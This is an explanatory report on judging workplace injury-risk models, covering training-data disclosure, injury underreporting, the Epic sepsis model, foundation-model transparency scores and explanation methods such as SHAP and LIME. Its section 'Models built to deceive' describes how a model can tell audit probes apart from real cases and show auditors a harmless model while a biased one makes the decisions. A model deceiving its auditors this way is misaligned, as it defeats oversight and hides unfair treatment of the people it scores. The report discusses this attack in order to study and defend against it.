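A few facts about the training data would mostly be enough for an employer to judge whether a safety score deserves trust, without seeing the supplier's whole dataset. A supplier that kept decent notes could fit those facts on two pages.

An employer would first want to know whether the data covers the kind of work it does. At the invented plant, it would ask how many of the jobs in the supplier's records were tank entries, how many of the tanks held sludge, and whether the crews were employees or contractors. A model can return a score of 12 for a kind of job that hardly appears in its data, and the employer can't tell from the score how little data supports it.

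Someone also had to decide what counted as an injury. The outcome y in each record might be 1 for any first-aid case, for a lost working day, or only for a compensation claim that an insurer accepted, and each choice produces a different model. If only accepted claims counted, a job in which gas made a worker dizzy for ten minutes went into the training data as safe.

The age of the data matters because workplaces change. If a plant has switched cleaning chemicals, records from before the switch describe the old hazards and omit the new ones.

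The supplier's test results depend on the data too. Developers normally hold back some records and test the finished model on them. If the same records, or near copies, were also in the training data, the model can do well by memorising the answers. The National Safety Council's *AI Glossary for Safety & Health Professionals* describes a related fault, called data leakage, in which developers train a model on information that it would not have when making real predictions. For example, a permit might have a field that supervisors fill in only after an accident. A model trained on that field would do well in testing but be useless before a job, when the field is still blank.

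The remaining fact is what went unrecorded. It is the hardest to establish, because the supplier may not know it either.

### How a badly reporting site comes to look safe

Suppose two sites are equally dangerous but differ in how well they record injuries.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True injuries in a year | 50 | 50 |
| Share that staff record | 80% | 40% |
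| Injuries in the training data | 40 | 20 |
| Yearly risk per worker that the model learns | 4% | 2% |

The model rates site B as half as dangerous as site A. It has done what training asks of it, since 4% and 2% are the predictions that best fit the records. The trouble is that a recorded rate r is the product of two numbers, the true rate λ and the share recorded q:

r = λ × q

The training data contain only the recorded injury rate, r. A recorded rate of 2% could equally come from a site with a true rate of 5% that records 40% of its injuries or from a site with a true rate of 2% that records them all. An employer could not tell which from another ten years of the same records. Site B could have almost 100 actual injuries a year, nearly double site A's, and still look slightly safer in the records.

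Now suppose the employer has a perfect explanation of the model. The average prediction across the two sites is 3%, and a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for an output, would show that being at site B lowers the predicted risk by one percentage point. This describes the model accurately, but a manager who took it as a description of site B itself would send the inspectors to site A.

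Ordinary testing would miss the error as well. If the supplier held back some of site B's records to test the model, the injury rate in them would be about 20 per 1,000 workers, just as the model predicted. To find the mistake, somebody has to look outside the dataset and ask how site B records injuries.

If both sites recorded 40%, the model would understate the danger at each but still rank them correctly. Rankings go wrong when recording rates differ between sites, but a fixed threshold, such as the plant's limit of 30, can give the wrong result whether or not the rates differ.

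### How much goes unrecorded

The percentages in the example are plausible. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 US studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers with a work-related injury or illness had not reported it to management or to a compensation programme. Site A, where 20% of injuries go unrecorded, is therefore at the low end of this range.

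The range is so wide partly because the studies measured different things. The 20% comes from apprentice carpenters who were asked about reporting any injury to management, while the 91% is the share of nursing-home workers with low back pain who filed no compensation claim. Most of the studies were one-off surveys that relied on workers' memories. An employer can't use these figures as a correction factor for its own data.

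Workers are much more likely to file a claim when an injury is severe. In one Michigan study in the review, 74% of workers with diagnosed repetitive-strain conditions filed no claim, compared with 25% of those who missed more than seven days of work. Underreporting should therefore affect a model that predicts serious injuries less than one that predicts all injuries, but the model will also have far fewer cases to learn from.

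The workers' reasons for not reporting injuries are fear, the bother of the process, not knowing how to report, and a belief that the injury was minor or part of the job. Kyung and colleagues conclude that low earners, ethnic minority workers and people who see their workplace as unsupportive face the most barriers. This is a problem for injury prediction, because a site where people are afraid to report injuries may well be dangerous.

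More injuries can be lost between the employer and the national statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics runs an annual survey of employers, and in Washington state researchers found that it included only about 70% of the compensation claims it should have. Some employers were confused about the record-keeping rules. Compensation records are also incomplete. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a comparison of individual cases in six states, which found that over 180,000 injuries involving lost work time were missing from the compensation systems, almost 340,000 were missing from the Bureau's survey, and around 69,000 were missing from both.

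Experts dispute how large the national undercount is. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* notes that estimates vary widely with the method and the state, and that some research finds the undercount small. For a model that ranks sites, the average undercount matters less than how much undercounting varies between sites. Even if the national undercount is small, a site like B could still have a severe undercount.

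There is a way to estimate what two incomplete lists have both missed. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compares two databases, one with 70,063 injuries and the other with 44,075, of which 31,189 appear in both. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears in the first (31,189 / 44,075, or 71%) estimates how much of everything the first list caught. The total is then

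N ≈ (70,063 × 44,075) / 31,189 ≈ 99,000

The two databases together hold 82,949 different injuries, so about 16,000 are missing from both. The study's own estimate, adjusted for age, sex and country of birth, is 13,522. Under-reporting was 22.6% among people in precarious jobs and 15% among those in standard ones. The weak point is the assumption that reports to the two databases are independent. Someone who reports to one is probably more likely to report to the other, and in that case the true number of missing injuries is higher.

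### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known case of a widely used model with poorly chosen data is the sepsis model that Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-records software, released in 2018. It scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

Epic told customers that its sepsis model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on about 38,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all hospitalized patients. Results at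 other hospitals varied widely, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list the likely reasons in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. One is that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards gives them no new information, though in old records it looks like a prediction. Another is that Epic had checked the model against non-clinical outcome labels, which raises the same problem as counting only accepted claims as injuries. The model also transferred poorly between hospitals.

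This first version was a penalised logistic regression, which is the weighted sum from the start of this report plus a rule that keeps the weights small. A statistician could have read it in an afternoon. Hospitals didn't see the problem with antibiotics because the model's details were secret. A list of its inputs and a definition of its outcome would have revealed both this problem and the labels.

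In 2022 Epic released a second version, which addressed the criticisms and let each hospital retune the model on its own past patients. The new model adds together many small decision trees and is harder to interpret than the old one. Wong and colleagues compared the two on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retuned the new version. The new version performed better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were consistent with the study's results.

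In the same study, one hospital system had to set its alert level at 14 and another at 37, on the same scale of 0 to 100, to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At those levels, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A plant that copies its limit of 30 from another customer is assuming that the right limit for tanks doesn't vary between sites in this way. On Epic's advice the model gave no usable score in the first hour to patients without a blood count, so the study left out those who already had sepsis by then, between 10% and 30% of all the sepsis cases at each site. A supplier could truthfully advertise the AUC for whole stays or for individual predictions, but the AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83 when the researchers judged each prediction separately.

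Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan results.

### What the makers of large models disclose

Hospitals could at least check Epic's scores against what happened to their patients. Safety staff who ask a language model about hazards rarely have a record of outcomes to check its answers against, so they depend more on what its maker discloses.

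The most thorough measure of this is an annual index of the companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models that other firms build products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 of them about the resources used to build the model, 30 about the model itself and 36 about its use. The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports for six more from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

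The average total was 40.69 out of 100 (the paper's abstract rounds it down to 40), compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The table gives each company's total and its results on two groups of training-data indicators. "Acquisition" covers where the data came from, and "properties" covers the data's size, languages and subject areas, and whether outsiders can inspect or recreate the data.

| Company | Total score | Data acquisition | Data properties |
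|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% |
| Amazon | 39 | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 20% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 41 | 31% | 15% |

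The fall from 58 is hard to interpret because the indicators, the list of companies and the companies' level of cooperation all changed. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were reworked from older ones and nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several stricter. Three of the four newly included companies scored well below the average. According to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and company-written reports tend to score higher.

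Still, some of the decline is real. Seven of the nine companies that were scored in both years got lower scores in the second, and a few stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text) but not in 2025.

The most useful finding for a safety department may be that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. A model could score high on a published safety exam because it can reason about hazards or because the exam was in its training data, and the customer cannot tell which.

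The 2025 edition of the index still appears to be the latest, though companies have since replaced most of the models in it. The index measures only what companies tell the public, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its model gives good advice about confined spaces. None of the 100 indicators covers whether a model was trained on accident reports or current safety regulations. The index also does not cover the specialist firms that sell injury prediction.

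### Why suppliers withhold data

Developers that withhold details of their training data usually cite trade secrecy. Anthropic gave Wan and colleagues the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A federal judge declined to suspend the law. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later.

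Cofone and Strandburg reply that a supplier can usually describe its data without hurting innovation, and their point applies to the facts an employer needs. For example, a competitor would learn little from hearing that a model's training data included 40 tanks containing sludge.

Copyright is probably the stronger motive for secrecy among companies that train on books and web pages. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that lawsuits have rewarded companies for keeping quiet about their data, and Wan and colleagues agree. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright lawsuit. A firm that trained a model on its customers' permits and incident records has no comparable worry about copyright.

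Incident records contain medical details and belong to other employers, who may have supplied them in confidence. Those are good reasons to keep the records private, but they hardly justify refusing to count them by industry, year and type of job. Google also raises the security concern that people who know a model's sources could plant false material in them.

Sometimes the supplier doesn't know the details of the training data. Orr describes how teams improvise as they build datasets, then write documentation that makes the process look orderly and leaves out why they made each choice. Once those people leave, nobody may be able to explain why the team included a set of records or how it labelled them. Other suppliers depend on a partner for the information or have signed contracts that forbid them to share it. An employer should want a supplier to admit when it doesn't know, because that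 is a reason not to use the product for permit decisions.

IBM met every indicator about the resources behind its model, while Mistral and Midjourney met none. Pressures that affect the whole industry cannot explain this difference, and Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure is largely a company's choice, though IBM has a particular incentive because it sells to businesses and advertises its data as clean. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that customers who ask can get answers. But one company that refused to take part told the researchers that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for firms with business customers.

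### Building on a bought model

Many safety products combine a general model from one company, extra training or documents from a second, and the employer's own files. The employer can find out different things about each part.

| Part of the product | Typical data | What the employer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's own files | Permits, procedures, incident log | Everything, including how well staff report |
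| The product supplier's additions | Records from other customers' sites | What the supplier agrees to disclose, ideally in the contract |
| The general model underneath | Web pages, books, licensed and artificial data | Usually broad categories only |

An employer should ask about the data before signing, when it can still make the purchase depend on the answers. It can ask how many relevant jobs are in the data, how an injury was defined, which years are covered and how the supplier kept test records separate. Some suppliers will have put part of this information in a datasheet or model card, which are standard forms for describing data and models.

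For the bottom row, the employer should ask which model and version the product uses. It can then look for the maker's public statements. The Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports behind the index. The employer should not expect much detail from these sources. Orr notes that OpenAI's summary under the California law lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, artificial data, and data from users and human labellers, which would describe almost any large model. The EU also requires a public summary.

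Choosing a model that anyone can download does not ensure that an employer can find out what data it learned from. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines 16 notable open releases and finds that none came with the account of its data that the standard definition of open source requires. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that did publish its model's data, along with the weights and training code. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM was the only company in the index to let outsiders such as auditors see its data.

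An employer can find some gaps without the supplier's help by testing the product on cases whose answers it already knows. The safety professional who asked about rupture disks and got an answer about relief valves in effect ran such a test by accident. The cases should come from the employer's own unpublished files, because published cases may have been in the training data. An employer could ask twenty questions about tanks with sludge to see whether the product handles them, but the answers would not show whether a failure came from missing data or from something else in the model.

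Testing a risk score is harder, because the employer would check it against its own incident log, and at a site like B a badly wrong model would pass. The employer can estimate how many injuries the log misses by comparing it with a second list. If the log shows 60 injuries, the site clinic treated 50, and 30 are on both lists, the Swedish method estimates the true total at about 100. The log has then missed about 40 injuries, which the employer should know before comparing any model with it.

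## How do explanation methods for predictive models work, and how far can they be trusted?

The supplier of the plant's model could add a panel that lists how much each input contributed to a job's score. This would be a post hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after the model has given its output. Many of these methods feed the model altered inputs and build an explanation from how the output changes. Because they don't examine the model's internal workings, they can be used on almost any model, but their explanations can be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model did, rather than merely sounding plausible.

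Most work on explaining predictive models uses Shapley values, local surrogate models, image heatmaps or counterfactual explanations. These methods explain different things, and many of the problems with them arise when people read one kind of explanation as if it were another.

### Shapley values

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied the idea to predictive models. Their method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the model's inputs in the same way.

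Suppose a simplified version of the plant's model has two inputs, a gas reading and the length of the shift. For one job, with a high reading and a long shift, it predicts a risk of 0.60. The method starts from the model's average prediction over a set of reference jobs, here 0.10. It then keeps this job's gas reading, fills in shift lengths from the reference jobs and averages the predictions, which gives 0.30. Keeping this job's shift length and filling in the gas readings instead gives 0.20.

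How much credit each input gets depends on which comes first. If the gas reading comes first, it raises the prediction from 0.10 to 0.30, and the shift length adds the remaining 0.30. If the shift length comes first, it adds 0.10 and the gas reading adds 0.40. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

gas reading: ½ × (0.20 + 0.40) = 0.30

shift length: ½ × (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.20

The two shares add up to 0.50, the distance from the average prediction to this one. With M inputs the method averages over every possible order, which comes to

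φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the credit for input i, the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the average prediction when the method knows only the inputs in S. The number of sets doubles with each input. Twenty inputs already make more than a million, so the software usually estimates the result from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula has three sensible properties. The shares add up to the prediction, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof covers only how to divide the prediction among the inputs once someone has chosen the reference jobs, so it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right.

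Suppose the supplier compares the same job with workers who are all on long shifts.

| | Compared with all jobs | Compared with long shifts only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Gas reading known | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Shift length known | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Both known | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Credit to gas reading** | 0.30 | 0.325 |
| **Credit to shift length** | 0.20 | 0.025 |

Both columns explain the same model's output for the same job. In the first, shift length accounts for 40% of the rise above the average. In the second, it accounts for about 7%, because the comparison group also works long shifts. Both are correct, since the first shows why the job scored higher than a typical job and the second shows why it scored higher than other long-shift jobs. A manager who saw only the second might conclude that shortening the shift would be pointless.

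In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue that every Shapley explanation contrasts a prediction with some reference group. They recommend choosing a group that fits the question and reporting a confidence interval, because the software works from samples.

They also found that SHAP, as originally defined, can give credit to an input the model ignores. In their example, a removal company's model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of whether the applicant can lift. In the company's data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, SHAP credits 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, which makes a blatantly sexist model look half reasonable. It splits the credit this way because it fills in missing inputs with values that tend to go with the known ones, and in this data someone who lifts well must be a man.

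Kernel SHAP, a common variant, fills in the missing inputs without regard to the known ones, and assigns lifting a value of zero. To do this, it runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a ten-hour job with the crew of a ten-minute one. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent. Inputs at a chemical plant would rarely be independent, so an employer whose software shows SHAP values should ask which variant the software uses.

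### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME, which fits a simple formula to a small region of a complicated model. To explain one prediction, LIME does the following:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case, for example the same job with some of its details changed.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the output.
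3. It gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum with only a few inputs to those outputs, and shows the weights as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model being explained, z stands for each altered copy, π(z) is larger for copies nearer the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using too many inputs.

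The result roughly describes how the model behaves for jobs much like this one. It does not describe the model's behaviour for other jobs or explain why this job scored above or below average, which is the question SHAP addresses.

A setting in the software determines which cases count as "much like this one". Suppose the predicted risk is flat up to a gas reading of 10 and then jumps, and a job has a reading of 9. LIME will find that gas has no effect if it gives weight only to readings between 8.5 and 9.5, but a large effect if it gives weight to readings between 4 and 14. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no simple formula that fits a model whose predictions bend sharply close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing users the result, which is good advice for anyone who sells such a panel.

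### Heatmaps

For images, an explanation is usually a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the parts of the picture that mattered most to the prediction. A camera system that flags a missing helmet might show a bright patch over the worker's head.

The simplest heatmap shows how much the model's score S for "no helmet" would change if each pixel x changed slightly (∂S/∂x, the gradient). These maps look speckled, so researchers have invented many refinements. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, and GradCAM uses one of the network's last layers, which gives a coarser map.

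A heatmap can show which parts of an image the model's output was sensitive to, but not what the model responded to there. A bright patch over the head is equally consistent with a model that recognises helmets and one that reacts to anything yellow above the shoulders.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. For the job that scored 0.60, the explanation might be that an ordinary gas reading would have brought the score below the plant's limit of 30 out of 100. *The Explanation Game* (2025), which shares its title with Merrick and Taly's paper, gives a formal version, in which a set of inputs is a contrastive explanation if some change to those inputs alone would change the output. The paper links this to "recourse", meaning what a person could do to get a different decision.

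This kind of explanation is the easiest for a supervisor to act on and the easiest to check, since anyone with access to the model can enter the altered inputs and look at the result. But a single job can have many such sets of altered inputs, and the definition does not specify which one to show.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the entries on a form, but those entries can change without the tank becoming any safer. For example, a lower gas reading lowers the risk score whether someone ventilated the tank or just held the detector near the hatch.

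### Does a heatmap depend on the model at all?

By 2018 heatmaps were popular, and people mostly judged them by whether they looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that a useful heatmap should pass.

The first test replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output end. This destroys what the network learned, so a heatmap that explains the network should change. The second test used a new network trained on images with shuffled labels. This network memorised its training images with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new ones, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

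Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM, failed. In the first test, their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized. This seems to be because these methods mostly trace outlines. Adebayo and colleagues got very similar pictures from an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The signs of its values changed almost immediately, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture after much of the network had been randomized.

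*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes the 2018 sanity checks depends on the task. It used networks trained on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the right answer was known. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. Failing the 2018 tests is therefore a weaker reason to reject a method than it first appeared.

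Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image model, found that the maps changed a lot when the weights were random, and concluded that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The result doesn't justify that conclusion, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong place.

### Models built to deceive

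Most tests assume that the model's builder wants the explanation to be accurate. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens if the builder doesn't.

The attack relies on the altered copies that LIME and SHAP make. Many of these don't look like real cases, so a second program can learn to tell them apart. The attacker uses this program to send real cases to a biased model and artificial ones to a harmless model, so the explanation describes the harmless one. Volkswagen's diesel software similarly reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test.

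Slack and colleagues tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The hidden models based their decisions purely on race in the first two cases and purely on gender in the third. After the attack, LIME's explanations almost always ranked an irrelevant input first. The attack was less effective against SHAP, but SHAP still gave misleading explanations for most of the people and communities tested.

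*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicated the attack and tested a new measure of explanation quality, AXE, which consistently scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. Other work, including *SHLIME* (2025), has tried to make the explanation methods themselves harder to fool. But *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of this literature, cites a 2022 proof that such deception remains possible as long as an auditor relies on post hoc explanations and doesn't inspect the model itself, even if all the model's predictions are public.

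SHAP explanations can be manipulated without building a special model to fool the method. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept the model the same and changed only how the data recorded age or race, using two US census datasets with about 46,000 and 26,000 people. Grouping ages into bands moved age by as many as 20 places in SHAP's ranking of inputs by importance. For one person, age fell from first to fifth. Merging certain racial categories reduced the apparent importance of race almost to zero.

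Analysts routinely group ages into bands for good reasons, so an auditor would have trouble proving bad faith. An honest supplier could also mislead itself this way. If the plant's software records gas readings only as "normal" or "raised", the panel may attribute less of the prediction to gas than it would with the exact figures, though the danger in the tank is the same.

### When explanations disagree

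Data scientists often run several explanation methods on one prediction, which helps only if the results match. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one of them said they had often seen methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where a past bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation, but favoured approval according to another.

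The researchers then compared six methods on eight models and four datasets, covering tables, text and images. The amount of disagreement varied enormously:

- **Tables:** For a neural network with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some cases.
- **Text:** Most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.
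- **Images:** LIME and Kernel SHAP nearly agreed when both worked with large patches of the picture (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked with single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

The strictest of these measures slightly overstate the problem, because they count a swap in the ranking of the third and fourth inputs as disagreement, even when both methods pick the same inputs. Disagreement is more serious when one method shows an input raising the prediction and another shows it lowering the prediction.

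Part of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a related method that multiplies each gradient by its input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures how the output would respond to a small change in an input, while the second measures how much each input contributed compared with a baseline. For example, a gas reading can contribute a lot to a score even if another small rise would hardly change that score. Sarpong and Commey say more generally that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes no sense until somebody states what each one assumes.

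That helps an expert who knows the assumptions, but Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners mostly don't reason this way. The team showed about 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. If specialists choose like this, a safety manager is unlikely to choose better. A supplier could also run several methods and show the customer whichever explanation looks best.

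*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would help people reading the explanations, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods with the same blind spot will also agree.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

The most serious challenge to these methods is a proof in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It shows that someone who sees only a SHAP or Integrated Gradients attribution can, in general, do no better than guess how the model would respond to a change in an input.

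In the simplest case, a model with a single input, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the model's average prediction. The two invented models below each score a job with a gas reading of 8.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk at a reading of 7 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| **Predicted risk at 8, this job** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Predicted risk at 9 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Average over reference jobs | 0.30 | 0.30 |
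| **Credit to gas reading** | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The explanations are identical, yet more gas raises the predicted risk in model A and lowers it in model B. A positive share therefore does not mean that raising the input raises the output. An input with a share of zero can still affect the prediction, because the prediction for this job can happen to equal the average even if a small change in the input would change it sharply.

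The theorem covers methods whose shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and which credit each input with its own effect when the model only adds up separate effects. It assumes that the model is flexible enough to bend in different directions in different places, as neural networks are, and that some reference cases differ noticeably from the one being explained. It does not cover models that are simple weighted sums, for which most methods give the right answer. It also does not cover plain gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable demands, a broader claim than Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

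Because the theorem concerns the worst case and real models may behave better, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five standard data tables and three image sets, training ten neural networks on each. They used the explanations to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the input had any effect near the case being explained. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and the gradient methods sometimes did much better on tables, but were also close to guessing on images. None of the data concerned workplace safety, and SHAP might do better on a model with a few smooth inputs, but the explanations alone would not show whether it had.

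Newer evidence fits the pattern. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) directly changed 116 features inside a language model and compared the effects with SHAP's attributions. The size of the attributions correlated modestly with the size of the real effects, at about 0.26 to 0.28, but there was no significant match in direction. Direction is usually what a safety manager wants to know, though this is only indirect support because components of a language model are very different from an injury score.

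Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a much simpler method, running the model again with different inputs. For example, someone who wants to know whether a higher gas reading would have raised the score can enter a higher reading. Checking one input for one job takes a few dozen runs, which a computer can do in moments. Searching ten inputs at once for any that matter can take about 20,000 runs, even for a model whose output changes only gradually.

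### The case for using them anyway

Explanation methods help people who build models find faults in them. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program was right 94% of the time on messages held back from training, but only 57% of the time on web pages from elsewhere. A version trained on cleaned-up data scored 89% on the held-back messages and 69% on the web pages. Most of the untrained people who saw LIME's explanations picked this second version, whereas choosing by accuracy on the held-back messages would have favoured the first.

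In another test they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning.

| | Before seeing explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

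The study had no comparison group, and being asked the same questions twice may have made some students suspicious. The fault was also extremely easy to see. Still, the change was large, and the same approach could catch the permit field that supervisors fill in only after an accident. If an attribution ranked this field highest, anyone who knew the form would see the problem. The evidence is less encouraging on whether explanations help people who have to decide about a single job.

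These successes don't contradict the impossibility result. A developer hunting for faults looks at many explanations, treats each as a hint and checks it by changing the data or retraining the model, so a wrong hint wastes only a few hours. A supervisor at a tank, however, sees one explanation and has nothing to check it against.

Defenders also say that many failures come from misuse. Merrick and Taly's reference groups and the split between the two kinds of gradient method both support this view. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind an attribution, because they hold that no method is free of assumptions. A supplier should state the SHAP variant, the reference group and how the software grouped the inputs.

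But if experts keep misusing a tool, the tool is partly to blame. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a 2021 study of cancer trials, published in *Nature*, in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem rules out that inference. A plant supervisor with a checklist won't interpret these values any better than those researchers did.

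### What an investigator may infer

After the accident in the tank, the investigator might obtain a SHAP explanation of the score of 12. Like a witness's recollection, it would be a lead worth following. Before relying on it, the investigator would want to know who ran SHAP and with what settings, and to rerun it on the same version of the model.

| Claim | Does the attribution support it? | Better evidence |
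|---|---|---|
| The gas reading helped to lower the score | Somewhat, if the method doesn't credit inputs that the model ignores | Rerun the model with other gas readings |
| The model ignored the type of residue | No, even if residue got zero credit | Check whether residue is an input at all, then vary it |
| A higher gas reading would have raised the score above 30 | No | Enter the higher reading |
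| The model does not penalise a particular group of workers | No, least of all if the supplier produced it | Inspect the model itself |
| Low gas readings make tank entry safe | No | Evidence about tanks |

The last row concerns causes in the world, which even a perfectly faithful attribution can't establish, because it describes only what the model learned from past records. Suppose that plants in those records ventilated every tank with a very high gas reading and gave the crew breathing apparatus. Few of those workers got hurt, so the model learned to associate very high readings with low risk. An accurate explanation would then show the high reading lowering the risk score. A manager who concluded that high gas levels are safe might leave out the ventilation that had protected the earlier crews.

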